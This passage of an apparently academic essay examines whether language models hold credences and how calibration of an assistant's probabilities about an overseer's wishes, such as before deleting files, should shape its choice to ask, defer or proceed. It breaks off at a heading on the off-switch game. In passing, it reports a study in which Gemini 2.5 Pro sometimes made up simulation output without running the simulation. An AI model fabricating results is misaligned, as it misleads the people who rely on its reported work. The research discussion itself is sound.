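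Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. Their figures don't apply to claims about preferences because their events were stock returns, but their method could be used there and has the advantage of not requiring outcomes. A developer could ask the system, in separate sessions, how likely it is that an overseer wants to be asked before every deletion, and how likely it is that she wants to be asked before this one. The developer can check that the first probability is no higher than the second without knowing what she wants.

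In the preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) traces some of the variation between contexts to the training objective. Suppose half the writers in the training data say that office workers like to be asked about deletions, and half say that they don't. The first group writes formally 80 per cent of the time, and the second writes casually 80 per cent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "they like to be asked" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. If the model uses these probabilities to price a $1 bet, an opponent can buy the bet for 20 cents, sell it back for 80 and keep 60 cents whether or not office workers like to be asked. More data wouldn't help, because both probabilities are already correct as predictions about text.

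This is good evidence for Kejriwal's reading of token probabilities. The two figures are accurate frequencies for two classes of writing, and they conflict only if someone treats both as credences about office workers. However, if the overseer typed the question herself, her writing style may be some evidence of what she is like.

### Changing with the evidence

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked whether language models revise probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. They first checked coherence, using 30 sets of questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, most sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked them in a single chat, only 10 per cent of sets did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only one of the 30 did for Gemma 4 31B, both Google models. The single-chat results agree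 with what Andrews and Sarkar found when they asked everything at once.

The tests of updating used two games. In 20 Questions, the model had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it rated how well every candidate fitted all the answers so far. To test whether the model was consistent with itself, the researchers compared these ratings with what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own ratings of single answers. In ProteinWorld, the researchers invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the model the prior and the exact probabilities of every result, so there was a correct posterior. Each game had 40 runs.

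Models that answered without reasoning first did badly at both. By the end, all five had on average put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the truth than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. Three of the models could also write out their reasoning before answering, and when they did, they came close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld. One also stayed mostly consistent with itself for up to ten answers in 20 Questions. A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that this version called for a simulation, but sometimes made up the output without running one. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

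A model that reasons and has the right tools can therefore compute a posterior from a prior and a set of likelihoods. It is less clear that the model has credences of its own, because in ProteinWorld the researchers supplied the prior and the likelihoods. Nobody can supply the probability that an overseer would write a particular message if she disliked questions, so the model has to judge it for itself. It also had to rely on its own judgements in 20 Questions, where even the best results held for only about ten pieces of evidence.

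### Guiding action

If a model's confidence works like a credence, it should affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide the strongest evidence that it can. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. Low confidence in the first round predicted declining in the second much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also measured the difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added it to the network while it ran. Pushing the activity towards high confidence made the model decline less often, and pushing it towards low confidence had the opposite effect. The models could also apply a confidence threshold that the researchers specified.

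Stakes are another matter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of λ points for a mistake. If c is the model's stated confidence, answering is worthwhile when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 4, the model should answer only if it is at least 80 per cent confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99 per cent confident. The researchers varied the penalty from 0 to 100, and the models still answered nearly every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 0.51 at penalties of 10 or more, yet its choices agreed with the rule only 19 per cent of the time. Telling the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

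These were models from 2025, and other work from that year is more favourable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about which contracts to accept were approximately rational, given the chances of success they reported. These findings may be compatible if models hold fairly steadily to a cut-off, or follow one they are given, but don't work out a new one when mistakes become more serious. The studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess. If it's right, an assistant with a fixed cut-off would be as ready to delete the only copy of a tax return as a duplicate photo.

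The three measurements also differ in what they predict. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show each answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Kumaran scored each measure by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the four models that answered without reasoning, calibrated token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80, while confidence stated on a scale of ten verbal categories scored 0.53 to 0.65. Stated confidence predicted which answers the model would later choose to show considerably better than it predicted which were right, typically by 0.13. Token probabilities predicted both almost equally well.

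The later decision might closely match stated confidence simply because the model relies on that confidence when deciding, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost useless for predicting correctness. So a stated "80%" may partly indicate the model's propensity to stick to its answer, which is little evidence about the overseer.

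Behaviour can't fully separate belief from desire, either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) concedes that an agent whose preferences vary with some fact behaves the same as an agent with beliefs about that fact, and it counts both as belief. Keeling and Street raise the same problem about probes. Counting both as belief is reasonable if the aim is to predict the agent, but it leaves the mentalist question unanswered.

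### Confidence about what a person wants

Nearly all of this evidence concerns trivia, exams, forecasts and puzzles. Fewer tests involve a person's intentions, and most of those look at when models ask for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a person tells a model to place a piece, and the description may fit more than one. The intended piece is fixed but unknown to the model, much like the overseer's view about her files. All three models in one part of the study asked more often when their elicited probabilities were spread over more pieces. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the researchers could not show that these models asked in the right cases.

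An earlier study, *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), found that models' confidence was high on nearly all items and only slightly lower on those where they asked for clarification. One model, Qwen-7B, asked less than 0.1 per cent of the time. These results are consistent with a weak link between uncertainty and asking, though some models hardly ever asked.

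Sometimes the number a system reports can't be a credence, because it isn't the probability of any single claim. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that tells an agent to rate its uncertainty about a user's request from 0 to 1 before it acts. On this scale, 0.5 means the user probably has a specific preference that she didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. An agent that is nearly certain the user has an unstated preference should therefore still write 0.5. The scale may well help the agent decide when to ask, but nobody could use the figure as a betting price.

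### Incoherent people and incoherent models

Andrews and Sarkar point out that psychologists have documented incoherent probability judgements in people too. If incoherence ruled out credences, people wouldn't have them either. Dragonevskiy adds that any limited mind, human or machine, can be coherent only to some degree, because nobody knows an efficient general method for checking whether a large set of probabilities is fully coherent.

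Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its actions well enough, can also accept some incoherence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from this view and examines how coherent models are when they screen for kidney disease, play the deception game Werewolf and forecast the results of social-science experiments. An interpretationist could say that GPT-OSS-120B has credences about stocks that depart from coherence by a fifth of a percentage point on average. For Mistral Small 3.2 the average departure is 20 points, and it is doubtful that any set of credences would predict its answers well.

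Coherence isn't sufficient either, and a model can achieve it easily. Dragonevskiy trained models against an opponent that searched for profitable bets. A model with 7 billion parameters became almost fully coherent, but it was also nearly certain about most items. An assistant like that would have little remaining uncertainty about its overseer to act on.

Variation between chats seems a bigger problem for attributing credences to a model than incoherence as such. A person who gives clashing answers on Monday and Tuesday can remember both and correct one. A model uses the same weights in separate chats, but it usually has no record in one chat of what it said in another. If it gives a probability of 0.8 in one chat and 0.6 in another where somebody has mentioned coffee, each figure may fit the rest of its chat. It would then make sense to attribute a credence to the model in a particular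 conversation, but not to the model as a whole.

That is awkward for an assistant that serves one overseer for months. Filbry and colleagues recommend systems that keep an explicit record of their probabilities across conversations. The system would then at least have a definite number to revise and act on, and a developer could inspect it. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for home and office assistants, would let users correct the assistant's inferences about them with replies such as "only when I am alone".

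### The designer's credence

The credence may instead belong to whoever reads the number. A farmer who knows how a barometer works can base a belief about rain on its reading, even though the barometer has no beliefs. Keeling and Street consider a similar idea, that researchers elicit useful probabilities from a model without measuring any credence. They reject it as an account of what scientists mean, but a developer can still adopt it as a policy.

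A developer's credence needn't equal the assistant's output. Suppose the assistant outputs 0.8 for a claim about an overseer, but the developer knows that such claims have been true 65 per cent of the time. With no other relevant information, she should be about 65 per cent confident. The output is evidence for her, just as the overseer's old messages are, and she can rely on it without deciding whether the assistant believes anything.

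Wang and colleagues tested this division of labour by having a separate program apply the penalty rule to the models' stated confidence. On the hard exam, this improved the average score of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not used.

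The arrangement has a drawback, because the developer has to choose the rule before she knows of most of the overseers it will affect. In advance, she can only have a credence about a typical case in which the assistant outputs 0.8, so she again has to decide which cases count as similar. The arrangement also works only if her program makes the decision. When an assistant decides for itself whether to delete a batch, nobody reads the number first, and the developer is relying on the assistant's own confidence to guide its actions as a credence would, which includes making it more cautious when a mistake would be worse. The models that kept answering as the penalty rose from 0 to 100 did not become more cautious.

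## What does a calibration test show?

A developer who relies on the assistant's figures will want to know how often claims with those figures have turned out to be true. Suppose she collects 1,000 claims about what overseers want, each of which the assistant put at 0.8, and finds through long interviews that 803 are true. The figures for these claims are close to calibrated. What she can conclude about the next overseer depends on how she chose the claims and whether they came from 1,000 separate questions or one question asked 1,000 times.

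### A sum and a count

Höltgen defines calibration for any finite set of claims. Let pᵢ be the probability that the system gives to claim i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The predictions are calibrated on a set of d claims if

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

The assistant is calibrated on a set of claims when its predictions add up to the number of true claims. If it gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to three claims, it is calibrated when exactly two are true, no matter which two. A prediction about a single claim can pass this test only if it is 0 or 1, so nothing the overseer reveals about this one batch of files could make a prediction of 0.8 calibrated by itself.

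A system can pass the test on a long list without having learned anything about anyone. Suppose it gives the first claim a probability of 0, and gives each later claim a 1 if the previous claim was true and a 0 if it was false. Its predictions then add up to the number of true claims among all but the last, so after 1,000 claims their sum differs from the total number of true claims by at most one.

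### Dawid's four kinds of calibration

Dawid distinguishes kinds of calibration by how the tester chooses the cases to average over:

- Overall calibration compares the average prediction with the share of true claims over the whole series.
- Probability calibration looks only at cases with the same stated probability. Of the days with a 30 per cent forecast of rain, about 30 per cent should be wet.
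- Subset calibration allows any group that the tester picks without looking at the outcomes or at the forecaster's information, such as every second day.
- Information-based calibration allows any group that the tester can pick using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

In a place where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent passes the overall and probability tests, but fails when the odd-numbered days are tested alone, because it rains on all of them. A forecaster who can foresee the weather perfectly passes all four tests. The system that copies the last outcome would be wrong every day and still pass the overall test.

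The earlier reward model that gives 0.7 to every folder has a similar weakness. If seven in ten folders contain financial records, the model is calibrated both overall and at 0.7, and it would probably also pass a test on every second folder. It fails once a tester uses the folder names to separate the folders with financial records from the rest.

Dawid calls a set of forecasts valid for a body of information if it uses only that information and passes every test that the information allows. He proved that any two sets of valid forecasts for the same information must converge as the series goes on. His simplest example is a questionnaire that sorts offenders into nine risk categories. If the category is all the forecaster knows, the only valid forecast for each offender is the actual reoffending rate in that category.

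A forecaster with more information would make different forecasts that are also valid. Among the people to whom the first forecaster gives 0.4, the better-informed one might give some 0.1 and others 0.9, but these forecasts must average 0.4 in the long run. With complete information, every forecast would be 0 or 1. This makes calibration well suited to a fixed unknown. The overseer's preference is already settled, but 0.8 can be a valid forecast that she wants to be asked if the forecaster can't distinguish her from a series of overseers, eight in ten of whom want to be asked.

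Dawid acknowledges several limits to this result. Changing the figures for any finite number of people wouldn't affect validity, so the theorem doesn't fix a value for this overseer. The valid figures may also depend on the order of the cases, and the theorem gives no method for finding them. More detailed information makes them harder to find, so Dawid suggests that courts might restrict risk assessments to a few characteristics, giving up some precision about the individual for a better chance of calibration. A developer could likewise limit the assistant's information to an overseer's job and her previous answers.

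### From group to individual, and from individual to group

Someone who learns that 80 per cent of users want to be asked, and so assigns a probability of 0.8 to this overseer wanting to be asked, is inferring from a group to an individual. De Finetti worked out when this is reasonable for a credence. Users are exchangeable for someone if her probabilities wouldn't change when the users were reordered. If she regards an endless series of users as exchangeable, she must be certain that the share who want to be asked will settle at some value, and if she learned that value, she should adopt it as her probability for each user.

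Exchangeability is easy to lose, though. If she learns that one overseer recently lost a folder, she can still believe the 80 per cent figure for the group, but she no longer has a reason to apply it to that overseer. The choice of reference class therefore depends on what she knows.

Dawid's alternative goes from individuals to groups. It starts with a probability for each person, from whatever source, and checks whether the probabilities together match what happens. The people need not be similar, and the claims can be about different things. A calibration test also starts from individual probabilities, so it can assess an assistant that gives a probability of 0.8 to a claim about one overseer's preferences because of an old message, and 0.8 to a claim about another's because of her job.

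But a developer who uses the result to decide how far to trust the next claim at 0.8 has to infer from the group back to the individual. She needs to regard the new claim as exchangeable with the earlier claims at 0.8, and she may know something about the overseer that rules this out. The test therefore measures a frequency directly, but it supports a credence about this overseer only with that further judgement. Dawid makes a similar argument about a prisoner who is up for parole. He thinks that if a forecaster has passed a suitable set of tests, others can have "some limited confidence" in the forecaster's figure for this prisoner. He would not judge the forecaster by how close the figure comes to the prisoner's objective risk, because he thinks no such risk exists.

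### What Bayes' theorem guarantees

A posterior has a calibration guarantee of its own, which follows from two assumptions. Each overseer's preference must be a random draw from the prior, and the evidence about her must arise as the statistical model describes. Let A be the claim that she wants to be asked, and let q(y) be the posterior probability of A after evidence y. Adding up over all the bodies of evidence for which q(y) is 0.8 gives

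P(A and q = 0.8) = Σ P(A | y) P(y) = Σ 0.8 P(y) = 0.8 × P(q = 0.8)

Dividing both sides by P(q = 0.8) gives P(A | q = 0.8) = 0.8, so claims with a posterior of 0.8 are true 80 per cent of the time.

The earlier example of a single pick, with its rates of 90 and 30 per cent, shows this. Suppose that 4,000 of 7,000 overseers want to be asked. About 3,600 of them will pick the message that asks first, along with about 900 of the other 3,000. The assistant gives each of these 4,500 overseers a posterior of 0.8 for wanting to be asked, and 3,600 of them, or 80 per cent, do. It gives the remaining 2,500 a posterior of 0.16, and 400 of them, or 16 per cent, want to be asked.

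The guarantee holds on average over the prior, but not for each overseer. An overseer who doesn't want to be asked will still pick the message that asks first in 30 per cent of cases. Each time, the assistant will give 0.8 to the claim that she wants to be asked, and the claim will be false. For an overseer who does want to be asked, the claim is always true, so it isn't true 80 per cent of the time for any individual overseer.

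Intervals show the same thing less starkly. The earlier overseers' file thresholds have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in their answers have the same standard deviation. An interval that contains 80 per cent of the posterior contains the right threshold for 80 per cent of these overseers. For an overseer whose threshold is 30, however, it contains the threshold 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent if the threshold is 50 and only 12 per cent if it is 60. The prior pulls the interval towards 30, so it contains the threshold more often for typical overseers and less often for unusual ones. An 80 per cent confidence interval is wider, but it contains the right threshold 80 per cent of the time for each overseer.

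If the prior is wrong, calibration is not guaranteed even on average. If only one overseer in five wants to be asked, and the assistant still uses the prior of 4/7, the claims it makes with probability 0.8 will be true just 43 per cent of the time. More evidence about each overseer would usually reduce the error. For models with a fixed number of parameters, under mild conditions, the prior's influence disappears as data accumulate and Bayesian intervals approach the right coverage (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem).

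Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that modern machine learning can't rely on this theorem, because a network often has far more parameters than training examples. The prior then matters a great deal, and developers have little guidance on how to choose it. They also point out that one can obtain a posterior by finding the distribution over models that minimises the average error on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. This optimisation doesn't account for how often the resulting intervals will be right. They conclude that a posterior is only a weighted collection of models, and that developers should judge priors by the coverage they achieve. They propose measuring coverage on average over possible training sets, for the worst training set, or by the share of training sets for which it is adequate.

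To demonstrate the problem, they simulated a regression with 20 unknown coefficients and only 30 observations. They drew the true coefficients from a distribution centred on zero, then tried 21 priors centred on the whole numbers from −10 to 10. When the prior was centred far from zero, prediction intervals that should have contained 90 per cent of new outcomes contained only about half. The researchers then used another 30 observations to work out how wide the intervals needed to be. The adjusted intervals were wider, and they contained 90 per cent of new outcomes for priors centred between −5 and 5. When the model also left out a variable with a large effect, the adjusted intervals still contained less than 90 per cent.

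Surprisingly, the unadjusted intervals contained fewer than 90 per cent of outcomes even with the prior centred on zero. That prior was slightly wider than the distribution of the true coefficients, so its intervals should have contained a little more than 90 per cent on average. The numerical approximation or the small number of runs (ten) might explain the shortfall. In any case, the simulation is better evidence that bad priors give bad intervals than that posteriors don't measure uncertainty at all. The advice to check a posterior against outcomes is sound, but the check gives only an average over new cases, so an interval that passed could still be a poor guide for an overseer with a threshold of 60.

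### Why a coherent forecaster expects to pass

Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. If such a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, each forecast equals the expected value of the next outcome under her own probabilities, given everything she has seen. Her errors therefore have no bias she could predict, and she must expect them to average out to zero. The same holds for any subset of forecasts she could have picked out in advance using her information. If the errors don't average out, something has happened that she was certain would not, and Dawid thinks this discredits her whole set of probabilities.

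But this certainty comes from the forecaster's own probabilities, so a forecaster with a terrible prior has it too. If she is sure that 4/7 of overseers want to be asked, she is also sure that 80 per cent of her claims at 0.8 will be true, and no number of failures will change her mind about the 4/7. A forecaster who treated the share as unknown would gradually correct her estimate, but her expectation of being calibrated would be no evidence that she had done so.

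The expectation also can't come true in every possible world. David Oakes showed in 1985 that no forecasting system of this kind can guarantee calibration on all the subsets that its information picks out. For example, if rain follows every forecast below 50 per cent and no other forecast, the forecaster will be miscalibrated whatever she predicts. Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that, in a certain mathematical sense, failure of calibration is typical of the sequences a forecaster might face. Few real sequences depend on the forecasts in this way, but coherence doesn't guarantee that a forecaster won't face one that does.

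Another difficulty is that the theorem is about endless series, and every real test is finite. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) notes that someone who truthfully reports the real probabilities of a random process will be calibrated in the long run, but may fail a finite test too often if the test's tolerance shrinks too quickly as the number of forecasts grows. With 1,000 independent claims, each with a 0.8 probability of being true, a test that required between 790 and 810 true ones would fail a perfect forecaster about four times in ten.

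### A thousand decisions

That calculation assumed the claims were independent. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 decisions, each relying on a claim with a credence of 0.8. A decision is an error if its claim is false. If the decisions concern 1,000 independent overseers, the mean number of errors is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200. The variance is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 160, so the standard deviation is about 13. The number of errors in such a series will be between 175 and 225 roughly 95% of the time.

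Now suppose that all 1,000 decisions depend on one unknown value, such as whether a single overseer wants to be asked before deletions. The assistant then has a 20 per cent chance of making 1,000 errors and an 80 per cent chance of making none. The mean is still 200, but the variance is 1,000² × 0.16 = 160,000, so the standard deviation is 400.

Many cases lie between these two. The table assumes that each overseer's preference is independent of the others' and determines all the cases that concern her.

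| Overseers | Decisions for each | Mean errors | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 250 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 13 | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 40 | about 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 126 | 32% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 20% |

The final chance is lower for one overseer than for ten because the assistant usually makes no errors with one overseer, although when it does make errors, it is wrong about everything.

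A large number of overseers doesn't guarantee independence either. The assistant might serve 1,000 offices and take "tidy up" as permission to delete in all of them. Whether people mean that by the phrase is then one unknown value shared by every office. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the total for n decisions at credence p is

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 decisions at 0.8, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 13 to 42.

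If all the claims depend on one unknown value, either all of them are true or none are, so an assistant that says 0.8 for each will fail a calibration test even if 0.8 was the right credence on the evidence. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because a coherent forecaster who learned the first answer would then move almost to 0 or 1 and be nearly right from then on. The assistant can keep saying 0.8 only if nobody tells it the outcomes or it doesn't learn from them, and the theorem covers neither situation when the claims share an unknown.

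A developer who sees such a record has observed one draw with a 0.8 chance of success, so she learns about as much from the 1,000 decisions as she would from one. She may mistakenly conclude from 1,000 correct decisions that the assistant is too cautious and should have said 0.99, or from 1,000 errors that its figures are worthless. To test the 0.8 figure, she needs many independent unknown values, so she should count overseers and shared assumptions instead of deletions.

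### When expected and actual totals agree

Calibration would be most useful if it showed how well the assistant's decisions will turn out. Höltgen proves a result of this kind. Let uᵢ(1) be the utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome, if claim i is true, and uᵢ(0) the utility if it is false. Suppose the predictions are calibrated on every set of claims that share the same uᵢ(1), and on every set that share the same uᵢ(0). Then

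Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)]

The left side is the total utility someone receives, and the right side is the total they would expect from the predictions. The proof is short. If the true claims in some set are each worth 5, their total value is 5 times the number of true claims. Calibration on that set means this number equals the sum of the predictions, so we can replace each y with the corresponding p. The same step works for the false claims.

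If the predictions for two policies both meet this condition, the policy with the higher expected total will also have the higher actual total. This is a better reason to maximise expected utility than an appeal to endless repetition, because it applies to a finite list of decisions and doesn't require the world to be random.

The condition about equal utilities matters a lot, because without it a calibrated assistant can underestimate the harm its actions will do. Suppose the assistant deletes 200 folders, and for each one it had assigned 0.8 to the claim that the overseer would accept the deletion. Half of the folders hold duplicates and half hold tax records. An unwelcome deletion loses one unit of utility for duplicates and 50 for tax records, while an acceptable deletion loses nothing. The expected loss is (20 × 1) + (20 × 50) = 1,020 units. If 160 of the claims are true, the assistant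 is perfectly calibrated across the 200 claims. But if 95 of the true claims are about duplicates and 65 are about tax records, the actual loss is (5 × 1) + (35 × 50) = 1,755 units. To prevent this, the assistant would have to be calibrated on the tax records separately.

Höltgen gives an example in which ordinary probability calibration is enough. Someone loses one unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and three by getting wet without one, and these losses are the same every day. If the forecasts are calibrated at each stated probability, they correctly predict the total loss from any rule of the form "take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above t". If the losses also depend on the wind, the forecasts have to be calibrated on more sets of days. Comparing every possible way of making the decisions would require perfect forecasts.

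The theorem also requires calibration on future decisions, and a developer only has a record of past ones. Höltgen partly addresses this problem by counting samples. If a system's average error over a large population of claims is 0.2, a sample of 200 will show an average error below 0.05 at most about 11 per cent of the time, and a sample of 500 at most 0.4 per cent of the time. A good record is therefore unlikely to come from a badly calibrated system, provided the record resembles a random sample of the population. But a thousand decisions for one overseer do not resemble a random sample of decisions for everyone.

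The theorem helps less with a few grave decisions, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer, where Höltgen doesn't expect calibration. With three predictions of 0.8, calibration is impossible, because they sum to 2.4 and the number of true claims must be whole. Höltgen thinks that past calibration still gives some reason to expect the more probable outcome, but that it may be sensible to be more risk-averse in such cases. An overseer with only one set of tax records is in this position. A company with thousands of customers may be right to use the expected cost of losing the records, but she may learn little from that figure about what will happen to her.

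### Is calibration mainly for communication?

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, claim much less for calibration. Höltgen quotes them as saying that its utility "comes in terms of communication" and that beyond this shared interpretation it "doesn't mean much". One reason for this view is that a purely mechanical procedure can produce calibrated forecasts. The system that copies the last outcome achieves overall calibration this way, and defensive forecasting extends the idea. The forecaster keeps a running record of past errors and chooses each prediction so that the record can't get much worse, whatever happens next.

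Perdomo and Recht apply this to a smoothed form of calibration, which treats nearby probabilities as almost the same. In one version, the total error after T predictions is at most √(2T), or about 45 after 1,000 predictions. This relaxed standard can be met even with the perverse weather. Other procedures keep the strict standard but choose some forecasts at random, so that the weather can't be arranged in advance to contradict them. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes such methods as "backcasting", because they repair the past record without really predicting anything.

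The same paper gives a practical argument for calibration as communication. At a large online retailer, one team made forecasts and another used them to plan. When the forecasters replaced their old statistical model with a calibrated and much more accurate neural network, the company lost money until the planners adjusted. The old model's figures had evidently needed some correction that the new ones didn't. If both models had been calibrated, the planners could have treated either set of figures as probabilities without changing how they worked. A developer who replaces an assistant's underlying model has the same problem if another program uses the assistant's stated probabilities to make decisions.

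Höltgen replies that, of two systems equally good at telling true claims from false ones, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. He adds that calibration on the relevant sets lets people choose a policy by the results it will have. He agrees that backward-looking procedures often just converge to the overall rate, and that refining them for smaller groups isn't much better than predicting each group's average.

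The two views conflict less than the quotations suggest. Höltgen's theorem holds however the predictions were produced, but it doesn't show that calibrated predictions are informative. A system that gives 0.7 to every folder can correctly predict the total loss from deleting them all, but it can't help anyone decide which ones to keep. That decision requires what forecasters call sharpness, the ability to give different figures to different cases. The Brier score reflects both calibration and sharpness. It is 0.21 for the system that always gives 0.7 and zero for one that has learned the overseer's rule, though both are calibrated. A developer who reports only calibration therefore doesn't show whether the assistant can tell its overseers apart.

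### Calibration measurements for reward models

*RewardUQ*, from a team at ETH Zurich, also measured the calibration of the four designs it compared. These were an ensemble of 20 small output networks, an ensemble of eight add-on modules, a model run 20 times with random parts switched off each time, and a single output layer with a Laplace approximation.

The team trained them on three collections of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The underlying language models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, though the two designs that needed more compute used models with at most 4 billion.

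The main measure was the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of claims that are true, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |share true − average prediction|

If 600 predictions average 0.8 and 74 per cent of those claims are true, while another 400 average 0.6 and 63 per cent are true, the error is (0.6 × 0.06) + (0.4 × 0.03) = 0.048. The error was below 0.1 for every design in the two models the team examined most closely, which have 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and it was typically below 0.1 in the wider comparison. Smaller models gave more predictions near 0.5 and tended to be slightly overconfident when their predictions were more extreme.

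An error just under 0.1 is respectable for a network but large for some decisions. With an error that size, claims given a probability of 0.8 could be true only 70 per cent of the time, and the error in a single bin can be larger than the average. The team also chose each design's settings partly by requiring an error of at most 0.05 during tuning, so a developer who doesn't tune for calibration may get a larger error.

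Each model also gave a lower and an upper bound for every probability. The team counted an error whenever the share of true claims in a bin fell below the average lower bound or above the average upper bound. This error was under 0.01 for the two models and typically under 0.04 across the wider comparison, though it rose sharply for one ensemble at 32 billion parameters. A low error is less impressive here, because a model that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would have no error. The team used a separate score to reward models for being confident when they were right.

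In these tests, a claim that one answer is preferred counts as "true" if the benchmark lists that answer as the preferred one. Each pair appears twice, once in each order, so a prediction of 0.8 for one answer comes with 0.2 for the other. Exactly half of the claims are therefore true and the predictions average one-half, so every model automatically passes the overall test, and only the bin-by-bin comparison is informative.

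The labels don't record what any particular overseer wants. UltraFeedback, the smallest training collection, contains AI feedback, according to the full title of its paper, so a model trained on it learns largely to predict another model's judgements. Even with human labels, a good score would be evidence about choice probabilities, not about credences in what people value.

An average can also hide poor calibration on unfamiliar requests. Suppose the assistant gives 0.8 to 1,000 claims, of which 900 resemble its training data and 100 don't. If 738 of the familiar claims and 62 of the unfamiliar ones are true, 800 are true in total and the assistant is perfectly calibrated overall. But 82 per cent of the familiar claims are true and only 62 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so a new employer whose requests are all unfamiliar will get the lower rate. RewardBench comes from a different source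 than the training collections, so the measured errors already reflect some change of material. But *RewardUQ* doesn't vary how unfamiliar the requests are, so it can't show how fast calibration gets worse as they become less familiar, or whether the bounds widen early enough to warn users.

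## Should the system ask, defer or proceed?

A developer who has measured how often the assistant's claims come true still has to decide what the assistant should do with its figures. Suppose it is about to delete a batch of files, and let p now be its probability that the overseer wants the batch gone. If she does, the deletion is worth 1 unit to her, and if she doesn't, it costs her 9. Keeping the files is worth 0. The assistant can also ask first, which costs 0.2 for the interruption and always produces the true answer. The expected values are

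Delete: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

Ask first: p − 0.2

Keep: 0

At p = 0.8, deleting is worth −1.0 and asking is worth 0.6, so the assistant should ask even though it thinks she probably wants the deletion. Asking is better than keeping the files whenever p is above 0.2. Deleting is better than asking only when p is above 1 − 0.2/9, or about 0.978. An assistant that couldn't ask should delete whenever p is above 0.9, so being able to ask should make it more reluctant to delete without asking.

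Some overseers find questions a nuisance, and the assistant may not know whether this one does. If it has 80 per cent credence that a question would cause her a loss of 0.1 and 20 per cent that the loss would be 0.6, the expected loss is still 0.2, so the same thresholds apply.

The source of the uncertainty matters if the same question will arise again. Suppose ten similar batches belong to one overseer who has a steady preference and won't see the results until the end. One answer applies to all ten, so deleting without asking is best only when p is above 1 − 0.2/90, or about 0.998. If the batches belong to ten people with independent preferences, each answer applies to only one batch and the threshold stays at 0.978.

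### An average of 0.98

Now suppose the assistant has 1,000 batches, each from a different overseer, and gives a probability of 0.98 that each overseer wants the batch deleted. If 980 of them do, the figure is perfectly calibrated. Deleting is worth 0.80 units per batch and asking is worth 0.78, so the assistant deletes everything, for a total of 800 units.

But 100 of the batches contain tax records, and only 90 of the overseers of those batches want the deletion. For this group, deleting is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 0.7. If the assistant asked about the tax records and deleted the rest, the total would be 870.

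On the frequency reading, 0.98 is correct. It is the share for all 1,000 batches, 0.90 is the share for the tax records, and the reading doesn't determine which to use. Treating the number as a propensity of the whole procedure has the same limitation. On the credence reading, 0.98 is a mistake, because a credence about this batch has to take account of everything the assistant knows, including that the batch contains a tax return. If the assistant can't recognise tax records, 0.98 may still be a reasonable credence, and deleting is the best it can do.

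The developer still has to find the 0.90, usually by testing calibration separately on tax records. The credence reading then explains why that result should override the overall average.

She doesn't need to measure every figure to three decimal places. Putting 0.98 two standard errors above the threshold would take about 16,000 independent claims, but a small error there would do little harm. If the true figure were 0.97, deleting would be worth only 0.07 less than asking. Most of the avoidable loss comes from groups well below the threshold.

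### The off-switch game

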